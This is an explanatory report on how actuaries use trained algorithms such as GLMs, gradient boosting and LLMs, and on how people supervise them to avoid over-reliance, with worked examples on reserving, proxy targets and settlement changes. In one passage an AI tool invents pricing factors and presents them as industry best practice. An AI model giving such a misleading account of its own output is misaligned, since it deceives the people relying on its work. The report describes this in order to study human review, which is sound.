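# Over-reliance on trained algorithms in actuarial work, and the supervision meant to prevent it

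## Actuarial work and the trained algorithms used in it

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future events, mostly for insurers and pension schemes. They predict, for example, how many drivers will crash next year, how long pensioners will live, or how much a bad hurricane season could cost an insurer. They have always used formulas for this, but increasingly they use trained algorithms, which are procedures whose behaviour comes from being fitted to data. These range from a regression formula with a dozen coefficients to a large language model with billions. They can predict better than the methods they replace, but they can also lead to over-reliance, which means giving an algorithm's output more weight than the user's evidence about its reliability warrants. The profession looks to human supervision to prevent this. How hard that supervision is depends on the task, the kind of algorithm,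 and how much of the result anyone can trace.

### Pricing, reserving and capital

The Society of Actuaries (SOA), a US-based professional body, divides actuarial models by purpose in its training course. According to the course's *Fundamentals of Actuarial Practice Module Introduction and Objectives* (2024), pricing determines what it costs a person to take part in an insurance or pension arrangement. A motor insurer, for example, charges a 19-year-old driver more than the driver's mother. Reserving determines how much money the insurer needs now to meet its obligations. A builders' insurer may hold a reserve today for injuries that nobody will report for another five years. Capital setting, which the course calls funding, concerns the company's future need for money. A home insurer might work out how much it must hold to survive a once-in-200-years storm season.

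Mistakes in these tasks come to light at different speeds. A motor insurer that underprices young drivers will probably see it in the claims within a year or two. A reserve for injury claims that settle slowly can stay wrong for a decade. If a capital figure is too low, the insurer may never find out, because a storm severe enough to show it may not happen.

### The control cycle

Goford (1985), in *The Control Cycle*, described how to run a life insurer by comparing its actual results with a model of the company, then using the comparison to update the model. The profession has since broadened this idea into the actuarial control cycle, its standard sequence of work, in which actuaries specify the problem, develop a solution, monitor the consequences and repeat. They can use a trained algorithm at any step.

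An actuary begins specifying a problem from an initiating problem, the question or observed change that prompts the work. Suppose a motor insurer's claims come in 8% above forecast. Before choosing a model, the actuary has to decide what needs explaining, since more accidents, more expensive repairs and younger customers would each call for different work. The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) describes AI tools that review competitors' public filings and summarise trends in weather and litigation. Even as background reading, their output can shape what the actuary takes the problem to be.

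Actuaries use most of the algorithms when developing a solution. The Society of Actuaries' *Fundamentals of Actuarial Practice (FAP)*, a fuller outline of the same course, divides this step into data, modelling, assumptions and validation. An algorithm can check the records that a pension scheme submits for its annual valuation, predict how many policyholders will cancel, or estimate claims for each customer. It can also help to choose scenarios, which are the possible future events under which the actuary calculates results. Life insurers run some models over very many scenarios, and the American Academy of Actuaries describes AI that picks out the most important ones so that actuaries can skip those that barely affect the result.

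The step ends with a figure or a recommendation, such as a price increase. For property and casualty insurance, the Academy describes a process in which simple models make the routine selections behind a new rate and flag the complex or influential ones for a person to review. In this process, the insurer can increase or reduce human involvement to balance expense against accuracy.

Monitoring means comparing expected outcomes with actual ones and looking for the source of any difference. It matters even when the earlier steps were done well, because outside forces can change the problem. An algorithm can back-test earlier selections at this step, and the Academy also mentions risk classification models that continuously learn from new loss data. In the motor example, an automatic refit could build the rise in claims into new prices before any actuary had asked what caused it.

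### Four kinds of algorithm

The International Actuarial Association's educational paper *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025) sorts models into three broad classes by how well people can explain their results. In a transparent model, the public can readily follow the calculation. In a partly explainable model, an analyst can show which inputs matter most but cannot easily explain how the model produced a particular figure. In an opaque model, neither the importance of the inputs nor the calculation is easy to explain. (These labels are not the association's own.) The boundaries between the classes are gradual. For example, anyone can understand a decision tree with a single split, but one with thousands of splits takes considerable effort to explain.

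A generalised linear model (GLM) is a regression formula in the transparent class. GLMs became the foundation of many American rating plans in the 1990s, and *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) still described them as by far the most popular pricing models in the industry. Insurers usually split the price into claim frequency, which is the number of claims per unit of exposure (such as a year of cover), and claim severity, which is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two gives the expected cost, assuming they are independent.

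For the frequency part, an actuary fits the GLM to policy records that show each customer's characteristics, the length of cover and the number of claims. The fitted model returns an expected number of claims for a policy:

expected claims = exposure × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are rating factors such as age and region, and the b's are coefficients that the fitting procedure estimates. Because the exponential turns a sum into a product, each coefficient acts as a multiplier. With invented numbers, a base rate of 0.08 claims a year, times 1.5 for a driver under 25 and 1.2 for a city address, gives 0.144 claims a year. At an average cost of £3,000 a claim, the expected cost is £432 a year before expenses and profit. An actuary can show each of these factors to a regulator or customer and try to defend it.

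A gradient boosting machine, or GBM, uses the same records and makes the same sort of prediction, but it combines many decision trees, as *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) explains. Each tree sorts policies through a series of splits (under 25 or not, city or not), and each new tree partly corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. The modeller sets the number of trees and their depth. The method can find combinations of factors that nobody thought to specify, which helps explain why *Tab-TRM* (2026) calls GBMs a de facto benchmark for predictive performance on insurance tables. The drawback is that there is no longer a short list of multipliers. The International Actuarial Association classes GBMs as partly explainable.

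Analysts often try to close that gap with tools such as SHAP, which attributes a prediction to the inputs behind it. In a January 2026 bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Raymond Sheh and Kevin Misener warn against reading too much into the result. Such tools fit a simplified account to a system's outputs for various inputs. Infinitely many accounts could fit any finite set of these observations, so the one the user gets may not describe how the system actually works. Sheh and Misener accept that this can be enough when a fraud detector only has to point a human reviewer towards unusual claims. But they argue that a system which influences coverage decisions might need a model whose inner workings people can read directly, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

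Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums, with the weights set in training. For pricing, actuaries train them on the same policy tables as a GLM to predict the same quantities, claim frequency and cost. Other networks take images or text. *Tab-TRM* describes one common design as a GLM on top of learned features, meaning that the network builds its own rating factors and then applies a formula like a GLM's to them. These factors have no names, which makes the model harder to review. Neural networks also fall in the partly explainable class.

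Whether trained algorithms predict better than generalised linear models (GLMs) depends on the amount of data and the algorithm's design. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, Richman (2026) trained several model families on growing fractions of a real motor portfolio and measured each family's error in predicting claim counts in data it had not seen. Every family improved with more data, but at very different rates. For the best, a network design called TabM, each doubling of the data removed about a quarter of the remaining gap between its error and the lowest error implied by the fitted curve. Enlarging a Transformer, the design behind language models, gained little, and GLMs remained strong baselines. Richman cautions that a better fit to claim counts does not by itself establish that premiums are adequate. That also requires a model of claim costs and allowances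 for expenses and for how customers react to the price.

Unlike all of these, large language models (LLMs) are trained on enormous collections of text and return text, program code or data in a requested format. The International Actuarial Association places them in the opaque class. Actuaries often use their output as input to another model. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to extract the injured body part, the number of body parts injured and the cause of injury from the descriptions of 3,000 synthetic workers' compensation claims. A GBM that used these details to predict claim costs had an 18.2% lower error on held-out claims than a GBM without them.

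The gain held up in thirty repeated cross-validation runs on that dataset. But when Hatzesberger and Nonneman checked 100 claims by hand, the LLM had put 91% in the right body-part category and only 83% in the right cause category. Although the model was better overall, the headline figure doesn't show which causes it got wrong. The researchers also stored the LLM's raw answers, because the same prompt can produce different answers from one run to the next, even at the setting meant to minimise variation. Sheh and Misener give a legal example of this instability. A judge used ChatGPT to help decide whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered the installation of a trampoline. Later studies got the opposite answer, and small changes to the prompt, such as adding the word "typically", shifted the results.

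### Actuarial judgement

Actuarial judgement consists of the informed choices an actuary makes where neither the data nor the rules settle the answer. The International Actuarial Association's model standard for general practice, ISAP 1, has sections on data quality, assumptions and methodology, which cover most of these choices. For data, the actuary may have to decide whether to include 2020, when lockdowns cut traffic, in a motor model. The SOA course defines an assumption as "any non-factual, non-verifiable item that the actuary relies on in a model", such as next year's rise in repair costs. The actuary also chooses the method, including whether to project unpaid claims from past payment patterns, which makes sense only if those patterns will continue. Finally, the actuary may adjust the result, for example by raising a reserve from £40 million to £43 million because a court has just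 widened what injured people can claim. If the first figure came from a trained algorithm, such a change is an override.

Actuaries delegated parts of their work to formulas long before they used machine learning. For instance, they use credibility theory to decide how much weight to give a group's own claims record relative to wider experience. In the version Richman describes, the group's own record gets a weight of n/(n + k), where n is its exposure and k is the ratio of the random variation within risks to the variation between them. If k is 1,000 policy-years, a group with 3,000 policy-years gets a weight of 0.75. The actuary still chooses which wider experience to use and is responsible for the estimate of k.

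LLMs can make more of these choices. At an SOA conference in 2025, Brittany Lee and Shirly Wang demonstrated a system of LLM agents (programs that plan and carry out a task in several stages) on a study of long-term care insurance. A user could ask whether the data were credible by age and gender according to industry convention. One agent searched industry papers for a criterion, another counted the claims in the company's tables, and a supervising agent compared the two and wrote an assessment. Lee and Wang likened this to what a human actuary would do, and it is close. The user therefore receives a finished assessment in which the system has already chosen the criterion, which is a matter of judgement.

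Building any model also involves less conspicuous choices. Hatzesberger and Nonneman took logarithms of the claim costs, grouped 224 different labels for body parts into eight categories, and let the computer choose among nine settings for the trees. These choices were reasonable, and they documented them. An actuary who receives only the predictions relies on such choices, perhaps without knowing that anyone made them.

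### How widely actuaries use these tools

The most direct figures on actuaries themselves come from *SOA Member AI Survey* (Alaimo, 2025), a questionnaire that went to members worldwide in the summer of 2025 and received 518 responses. Ninety-six respondents spent no time with AI, and about 80% spent some. Most spent less than five hours a week (57% of those with up to ten years' experience and 63% of those with more). The common uses were brainstorming and learning, writing or interpreting documents, and chatbots. Among users with more than ten years' experience, 80% named time savings as a benefit and only 19% named improved accuracy.

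The 80% figure counts anyone who spent time "learning about and/or using" AI or machine learning, including someone who only read articles. Alaimo gives no response rate, so readers cannot tell whether enthusiasts or opponents were more likely to reply. More than half the respondents had over 20 years' experience, and 85% worked in North America. Only about 4% named general insurance or property and casualty as their field. GLMs and GBMs are used for much of the pricing in that field, so the survey is a poor guide to the use of those models. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) invited members to a follow-up survey in its March bulletin, but the results do not appear to be out yet.

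The European figures count companies and cover only generative AI, the branch that includes LLMs. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, received survey answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries, which represent an estimated 80% of EU gross written premiums, according to iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). EIOPA (2026) found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. A further 23% planned to adopt it within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). About 64% of the reported uses were internal, such as data extraction, drafting, and assistants for coding and underwriting. Insurers named inaccurate output as the top risk, and 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. They also relied heavily on outside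 suppliers, buying finished products or building on models that another company had trained, so the people who check the output often cannot question the people who built the model.

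## What counts as over-reliance

An insurer that buys a model from a supplier relies on that model, as does an actuary who sets prices with a GLM that a colleague fitted last year. Whether this is over-reliance depends on how much weight they gave the model's output and what evidence they had about its reliability at the time.

Suppose a gradient boosting machine (GBM) estimates the reserve for a block of injury claims at £40 million, and the insurer's older method estimates it at £46 million. If past tests show the two to be equally accurate, the actuary might weight them equally and hold £43 million. On the same evidence, an actuary who holds £46 million gives the GBM too little weight, and one who holds £40 million gives it too much, even if the claims later come to exactly £40 million.

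### Grading the decision or the outcome

Many experiments use a simpler definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This definition works in a laboratory, where the researcher knows the right answers, but an actuary may not know for ten years whether a reserve was right.

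*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that it can lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions. Suppose an algorithm recommends approving two loan applications with exactly the same details, and the lender approves both. If one borrower defaults, grading by outcome means that the lender over-relied on the algorithm for that loan but relied on it appropriately for the other. The paper instead grades the strategy, so accepting advice is appropriate when the user can expect the algorithm to do better than they would themselves. This report's definition also grades the decision on the evidence available when it was made, but it allows for giving the advice partial weight and for checking the output first.

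Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a formal version. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and define the reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the AI:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

A person over-relies on an algorithm if they side with it in a larger share of disagreements than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. If the rational choice is to side with the algorithm in 70 of 100 disagreements, an actuary who does so in 90 is over-relying. Another actuary might side with it in 70 cases but pick the wrong 70. Guo and colleagues count that separately, as a failure to tell good recommendations from bad. Judged one figure at a time, though, the second actuary over-relies on some recommendations and under-relies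 on others. Judging each figure separately is more useful here because actuaries sign off individual figures.

### Neighbouring ideas

Over-reliance is a fault in how someone uses a model's output. It is distinct from model error, which is a fault in the output itself, and either can occur without the other. In an essay in the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *2025 AI* (2025), a collection of practitioners' accounts, the actuarial intern Nii Amoo Decardi Nelson describes asking an AI tool to build a simpler version of a group life pricing workbook. The tool invented some of the pricing factors, and its output described them as industry best practice. This was model error without over-reliance, because Nelson had spent a couple of weeks learning the original workbook, had already marked certain factors for reasonability checks, and so noticed the invented ones.

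Automation bias is the human tendency to accept automated output and overlook signs that it is wrong. It is one cause of over-reliance, but the two are easy to confuse. The text of the EU's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page conflates them by describing automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, because psychologists usually need repeated observations to establish it. Over-reliance is easier to show in a single case, since a reviewer can compare the evidence on file with the weight the actuary gave the output.

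People can also over-rely on an algorithm without any bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. The worker puts in the effort of checking, while the employer bears much of the loss from a mistake. Workers who are poor at finding errors may therefore delegate and check little, which suits them but harms the employer. The model also predicts that a small difference in checking ability can abruptly move a worker from one way of working to another. In an insurer, this could be an analyst who knows that a pricing model is unreliable but doesn't check it because that would take an evening. The weight that evidence warrants therefore has to reflect the stakes of everyone who bears the loss, including the insurer and its policyholders.

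Over-reliance is also different from trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour that trust can encourage, but that also depends on things like time pressure. The analyst in the last example over-relies on a model despite distrusting it.

Relying on a tested tool can be fully justified even if nobody can trace every step of its calculation. In "The Actuary and the Algorithm", another essay in the same collection, Niranjan Rajandran describes an experiment with GBMs for reserving. The GBM was 15% more accurate than the chain-ladder method, which projects future claims from the pattern of past ones, and its results were more stable. But the chief financial officer wanted to know why the model gave its figure. Rajandran's team responded with SHAP values, "what if" tests (such as assuming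 an average level of litigation), and a report comparing the GBM's reserves with the chain-ladder's.

The comparison with the chain-ladder is the best evidence of the three. The team used SHAP to attribute a $2 million rise to litigation and a downturn in manufacturing, but, as the previous section noted, a SHAP explanation may not describe how the model works. Rajandran's essay is a personal account and gives no class of business, sample size or error measure for the 15%. An actuary at another insurer would need to repeat the comparison on their own claims before giving a GBM the same weight.

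Under-reliance means giving an output less weight than the evidence warrants. If the 15% gain is real, an actuary who always overrides the GBM to match the chain-ladder loses accuracy. Outcome-graded scoring can hide under-reliance. Guo and colleagues describe experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they used the advice too little. Yet under the usual scoring, most of the loss came from wrong advice they had accepted, so it counted as over-reliance.

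### Three test cases

An actuary who properly checks an algorithm's figure before accepting it has not over-relied on the algorithm, even if the figure turns out to be wrong. Suppose an algorithm proposes a reserve of £40 million. The actuary tests the algorithm on earlier years, compares its figure with one from a second method, asks the claims department whether anything has changed, and accepts the figure. A year later, an unexpected court ruling pushes the cost to £48 million. *In Search of Verifiability* makes the same point with a patient who sees the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome.

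A check has to be able to find the mistakes that matter. If a data feed has dropped a month of claims, re-running the algorithm on the same feed will reproduce the same reserve. An actuary who takes the matching figures as confirmation is over-relying on the algorithm, despite having done a check.

If the figure is right but nobody checked it, outcome-graded scoring counts this as a success, but under the definition used here, whether the actuary over-relied depends on what they already knew. If the model has performed well on hundreds of similar cases and nothing relevant has changed, the earlier tests may be enough evidence. Without such a record, the actuary over-relied and was lucky. At a Society of Actuaries Research Institute panel (2026), one speaker worried about this problem in training, where students can now produce "polished answers that may be right" without the thinking needed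 to defend them.

Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people had relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. That criterion would also cover cases in which the AI's output happened to be correct, but these are hard to count because few people file a report when nothing goes wrong.

The last case is a supplier's model that the actuary cannot inspect. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Professionalism in the Age of AI* calls this the main professional difficulty with AI and other complex models, because the actuary does not always know how they work or what data they were trained on. The problem can also arise inside a firm. In a monitoring pilot, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets technical standards for UK actuaries, found that practitioners sometimes rely on models developed centrally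 within their own organisation.

An actuary who can't inspect a model has less evidence about it, but still has some. Suppose a home insurer buys a score that rates roof condition from aerial photographs. The actuary can compare the scores with the insurer's own storm claims. If houses with bad scores have claims twice as often, the insurer has a reason to charge their owners more. It has much less reason to use the score in a region with different roofs, because it has no claims there to test the score against and can't see which features the model uses.

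According to the Actuarial Post's *Research published on the use of AI and ML in actuarial work*, practitioners named "over-reliance on results without understanding their limitations" as a risk. The word "limitations" is important because an actuary can learn where a model fails without learning how it works, although this is usually harder. A later section covers what professional standards and law require actuaries to ask of a supplier.

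### When review pays

Checking costs money, and reviewers sometimes replace a good figure with a worse one. A simple rule is that a review pays if

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·H

On the left, p is the chance that the output contains a material error, d is the chance that the review finds it, and L is the loss avoided by correcting it. On the right, c is the cost of the review, f is the chance that the reviewer overrides a correct output, and H is the harm this does.

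In an invented example, a reserve has p = 2%, d = 60%, L = £5 million, c = £20,000, f = 5% and H = £200,000. The expected benefit of a review is 0.02 × 0.60 × £5 million = £60,000. The expected cost is £20,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × £200,000 = £29,800, so the review is worth its cost. The table shows cases with different inputs.

| Inputs | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
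| As above | £60,000 | £29,800 | Yes |
| d falls to 20% | £20,000 | £29,800 | No |
| p falls to 0.5% | £15,000 | £29,950 | No |
| f rises to 30% | £60,000 | £78,800 | No |
| d falls to 20%, L rises to £20 million | £80,000 | £29,800 | Yes |

With the original figures, the reviewer has to find about 30% of material errors to break even. The experiments on automation bias in a later section provide some evidence on whether real reviewers find that many.

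*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for data that software extracts from financial documents. There, review is worthwhile if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that a field is correct and r is the chance that it is still wrong after review. If reviewers never spoil a correct field, then r = p(1−d), and the condition reduces to p·d·L > c. The paper mentions errors introduced during review as a complication. The term (1−p)·f·H accounts for these errors, and so for the harm from under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of this harm, since measures against automation bias can lead people to discount good output.

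The hardest input to estimate is often p, because a short record without errors is weak evidence that p is low. If n independent outputs contain no errors, an actuary can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). In the reserve example, review stops being worthwhile once p drops to about 1%. Showing that p is that low would take about 300 error-free results, or 75 years of quarterly reserves. A model that classifies thousands of claims a month could produce that many results within days, provided someone checks the classifications.

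It is usually safer to overestimate an AI's error rate than to underestimate it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts for errors that take five minutes on average to find. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per draft, including time spent dealing with missed errors. One who thinks they are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. These figures apply only if errors are frequent enough for both workers to do some checking, and they depend on a particular formula for how quickly people find errors. Under any such formula, though, workers who underestimate the error rate check less and miss more errors.

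The rule compares one kind of review with no review, so it cannot show that the review is the best available. In the reserve example, a £5,000 check that found half the errors would have a net benefit of £35,200, compared with £30,200 for the £20,000 review. The rule also does not show that people should review everything. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, give an example in which radiologists review some of the mammograms that an AI system reads. The best share to review was 33% in routine screening and 46% in diagnostic work. Those percentages depend on assumed cost curves, but in almost every alternative in the paper, it was still best to review some but not all of the mammograms.

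### The argument for supervision

The case for having people supervise trained algorithms in actuarial work rests on four premises:

1. An algorithm answers the question fixed by its data and target (the quantity it learns to predict or optimise).
2. This can differ from the question that matters.
3. The output need not reveal the difference.
4. A competent reviewer can find it at acceptable cost.

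If all four hold, insurers should pay for competent review wherever the rule above justifies it. The first three show only that a mistake can get through unnoticed. Without the fourth, an insurer might do better to stop using the algorithm or accept the occasional loss.

Refuting the first premise would require showing that algorithms reliably produce answers to the intended question even when their data and target fit a different one. For instance, a motor insurance model trained on claims reported within a year would have to predict all claims, including those reported later. LLMs are the most likely counterexample, because a user can explain the purpose in words and the LLM's output may say that the data do not fit it. A researcher could test this by giving an LLM deliberately mis-specified tasks and counting how often its output identifies the mismatch.

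The second premise is only that the two questions can differ, so one real example is enough to establish it. Rajandran gives one, a car insurance model that unfairly penalised certain zip codes because it had linked urban density with claim frequency and did not account for the socioeconomic background. The Actuary Magazine's *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026) adds a hypothetical case in which a model optimised for customer retention keeps people in products that no longer suit them. A stronger objection would be that such gaps are too rare or too small to matter. Evidence for that would be a large sample of actual prices and reserves in which correcting the question hardly ever changed the decision.

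The third premise would fail in practice if a model's outputs came with a reliable warning, such as an error range that widened whenever the model was applied to the wrong question. The Actuary Magazine argues that a model can produce a narrow range around a badly wrong result if the world has changed since its training. Rajandran reports that accuracy "erode[d] silently" as conditions moved away from a model's training data. Refuting the premise would require showing that standard diagnostics catch nearly all such failures with few false alarms. An insurer could then call in a person only when an alarm went off.

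The fourth premise is the easiest to measure directly. In a planted-error test, an insurer adds known mistakes to work before its reviewers see it and counts how many they find. It can also count how many correct figures they wrongly change. The results give estimates of d and f. The premise would be false if qualified reviewers with realistic deadlines missed most of the mistakes that matter, or if they did so much harm by changing correct figures that review lost money even at high stakes. It would also be much weaker if software found the same mistakes for less money, since the insurer would then have a reason to check the output but little reason to have a person do it.

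## Starting from the wrong problem

If an actuary misunderstands the problem at the start, careful work afterwards will not correct the result. In the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's July 2026 bulletin, the former consulting actuary Aree Bly remembers spending hours as an analyst trying to make an old model fit new work, before going back to ask what problem needed solving. Bly could tell something was wrong because those models crashed or returned nonsense, whereas a trained algorithm will often return a plausible figure for the wrong problem.

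Actuarial work can start from the wrong problem in three ways. The algorithm may predict a convenient substitute for what matters, someone may mistake a correlation for a cause, or a change in the insurer's own operations may look like a change in risk. All three mistakes belong to the first step of the control cycle. The Actuaries Institute's *Check Your AI*, by Fei Huang, lists questions to ask at that step, such as whether the model will optimise only the firm's profit or also customers' welfare.

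### Predicting a convenient substitute

The quantity that matters is often hard to measure, so modellers train the algorithm on something they have on record. For example, a health insurer may want to know who needs care, but its database records what it paid.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines what happened when American health systems made this substitution. The systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

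The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, target and predictions, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

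The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to treatment. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore understated their needs.

A validator who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong, which supports the premise that an output may not reveal the mismatch. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries used cost as its measure of accuracy in evaluating ten widely used algorithms, including this one. Cost is a sensible measure for setting health premiums but a poor one for deciding who needs a nurse.

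To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each algorithm.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
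| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, but the choice nearly doubled the Black share of the group.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. This is weak evidence against human review in general, because administrative rules also affected enrolment, and the doctors were judging individual patients and had not been asked whether cost was the right target.

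The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Part of the remedy was simple. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The paper describes a wider rollout as a goal for later versions.

Later research has made such problems easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a method called AEquity to the same problem. With only 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, AEquity could identify which of three candidate targets gave the least bias, though a person still has to propose the candidates.

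*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses these patients to study which inputs a model should have when it predicts a substitute for the outcome of interest. Adding inputs does not always help. For instance, including distance from a hospital might improve a forecast of spending by lowering the scores of people who struggle to get treated.

In the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's bulletin, Martin Melconian, who runs an AI governance firm, uses the Obermeyer case to argue that mistakes about a model's purpose usually do more damage than mistakes in measuring its performance. This is an informed opinion based on experience, and Melconian gives no count of failures.

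### Taking a correlation for a cause

The care-management algorithm also relied on an assumption about cause. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients whom a programme would help most is a causal question. Health systems turned it into a prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, which may be false. Someone with advanced kidney failure could need more care than someone with newly diagnosed diabetes, yet gain less from a nurse's phone calls.

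Predictive models find associations and cannot be relied on to assess causation, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Big Data and Algorithms in Actuarial Modeling and Consumer Impacts* (2022). An association may be enough to set a price. Suppose drivers who own dashboard cameras make 6 claims a year per 100 drivers, and other drivers make 8. An insurer can reasonably charge camera owners less as long as this pattern lasts, even if the only reason for the pattern is that careful people buy cameras.

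The insurer can lose money by acting on the association. Say it has 90,000 customers without cameras, and an algorithm recommends giving each of them one for £40, which would cost £3.6 million. With an average claim of £3,000, two fewer claims per 100 drivers would save £60 a driver, or £5.4 million. If the cameras don't change how people drive, the insurer loses everything it spent on them. The algorithm's forecasts for existing camera owners would still be accurate, so testing them on past data would not reveal the mistake.

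The insurer could test whether the cameras reduce claims by running a randomised trial, giving cameras to 5,000 drivers chosen at random and comparing them with 5,000 others. If the cameras work as hoped, the first group should make about 300 claims in a year and the second about 400, a gap too large to put down to chance. The cameras would cost £200,000.

The American Academy of Actuaries calls randomised trials the gold standard but accepts that most actuarial models fall short of it. An insurer cannot randomly assign people to jobs or cities, so the actuary has to use research and experience to look for other explanations. Melconian lists shift work, income, age and living in a city as other explanations for late-night driving, which some motor insurers record through devices in the car. An insurer that treats every late-night trip as a sign of recklessness may penalise nurses who work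 night shifts.

### Mistaking the insurer's own change for a change in risk

Insurers often estimate the final cost of a year's claims from what they have paid so far. Suppose a motor insurer's claims cost £100 million a year and it normally pays £50 million of that within 12 months, so it projects the final cost by doubling first-year payments. Then the claims department hires more staff and settles claims faster, and the insurer pays £60 million in the first 12 months. The accidents and repair bills are the same as before, so the final cost is still £100 million, but the method projects £120 million.

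A pricing tool built on this projection recommends raising prices by about 20% in response to a deterioration that did not happen. The reserve is also too high, at £60 million when only £40 million remains to be paid.

The payment total cannot show what went wrong, because a real deterioration could also produce £60 million. The insurer can distinguish the explanations by looking at claim counts and the average payment. In the table below, the insurer normally has 20,000 claims with an average cost of £5,000. Customers report 90% of them within 12 months, and the insurer closes half. For simplicity, it pays each claim in full on closing it, and claims that close early or late have the same average cost.

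| At 12 months | Normal year | Faster settlement | More claims | Dearer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported | 18,000 | 18,000 | 21,600 | 18,000 |
| Claims closed | 10,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Closed, as a share of the final number | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Average payment | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £6,000 |
| Total paid | £50m | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| Projected cost | £100m | £120m | £120m | £120m |
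| True cost | £100m | £100m | £120m | £120m |

The insurer was probably settling claims faster, since it closed a larger share of them. More frequent accidents would have increased the number of reported claims, and more expensive repairs would have raised the average payment, but neither figure rose. The actuary can confirm that settlement sped up by calling the claims department.

Refitting the model each year would correct the error only slowly. Suppose the insurer pays all remaining claims in the second year and projects with the average growth factor of the last five complete years. After one complete year of faster settlement, the average combines four factors of 2 with one of 1.67, so the projection falls only to £116 million. The projection takes five such years to return to £100 million, and by then the insurer may have lost many customers to cheaper rivals.

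### The Berquist–Sherman adjustment

Berquist and Sherman (1977), in *Loss Reserve Adequacy Testing*, described a correction that still carries their names. It restates past payments as if the insurer had always settled claims at its latest speed:

1. Project the final number of claims for each accident year (the year in which the accidents happened), and divide the number closed so far by it. If this ratio changes from year to year among claims of the same age, settlement speed may have changed.
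2. Take the latest ratio at each age as the standard. The most recent payments then need no adjustment.
3. For each earlier year, calculate how many claims the insurer would have closed at the standard ratio, and estimate what it would have paid by then.
4. Work out new growth factors from the restated payments, and apply them to the latest actual payments.

In the example, the standard ratio at 12 months is 60%. If the insurer had closed 60% of its claims by that point in earlier years, it would have paid £60 million instead of £50 million. The growth factor becomes 100/60, or about 1.67. Multiplying the latest £60 million by this factor gives £100 million, which is correct.

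Real claims that close late often cost more than those that close early, so the third step needs a curve. Berquist and Sherman used Y = a·e^(bX), where X is the number of claims closed, Y is the total paid, and a and b are fitted to the data. For car accidents in 1969, the standard ratio at 36 months corresponded to 6,926 closed claims. The insurer had paid $5,398,000 when 6,616 claims were closed and $7,496,000 when 7,192 were closed. The curve through these two points gives $6,441,000 at 6,926 claims.

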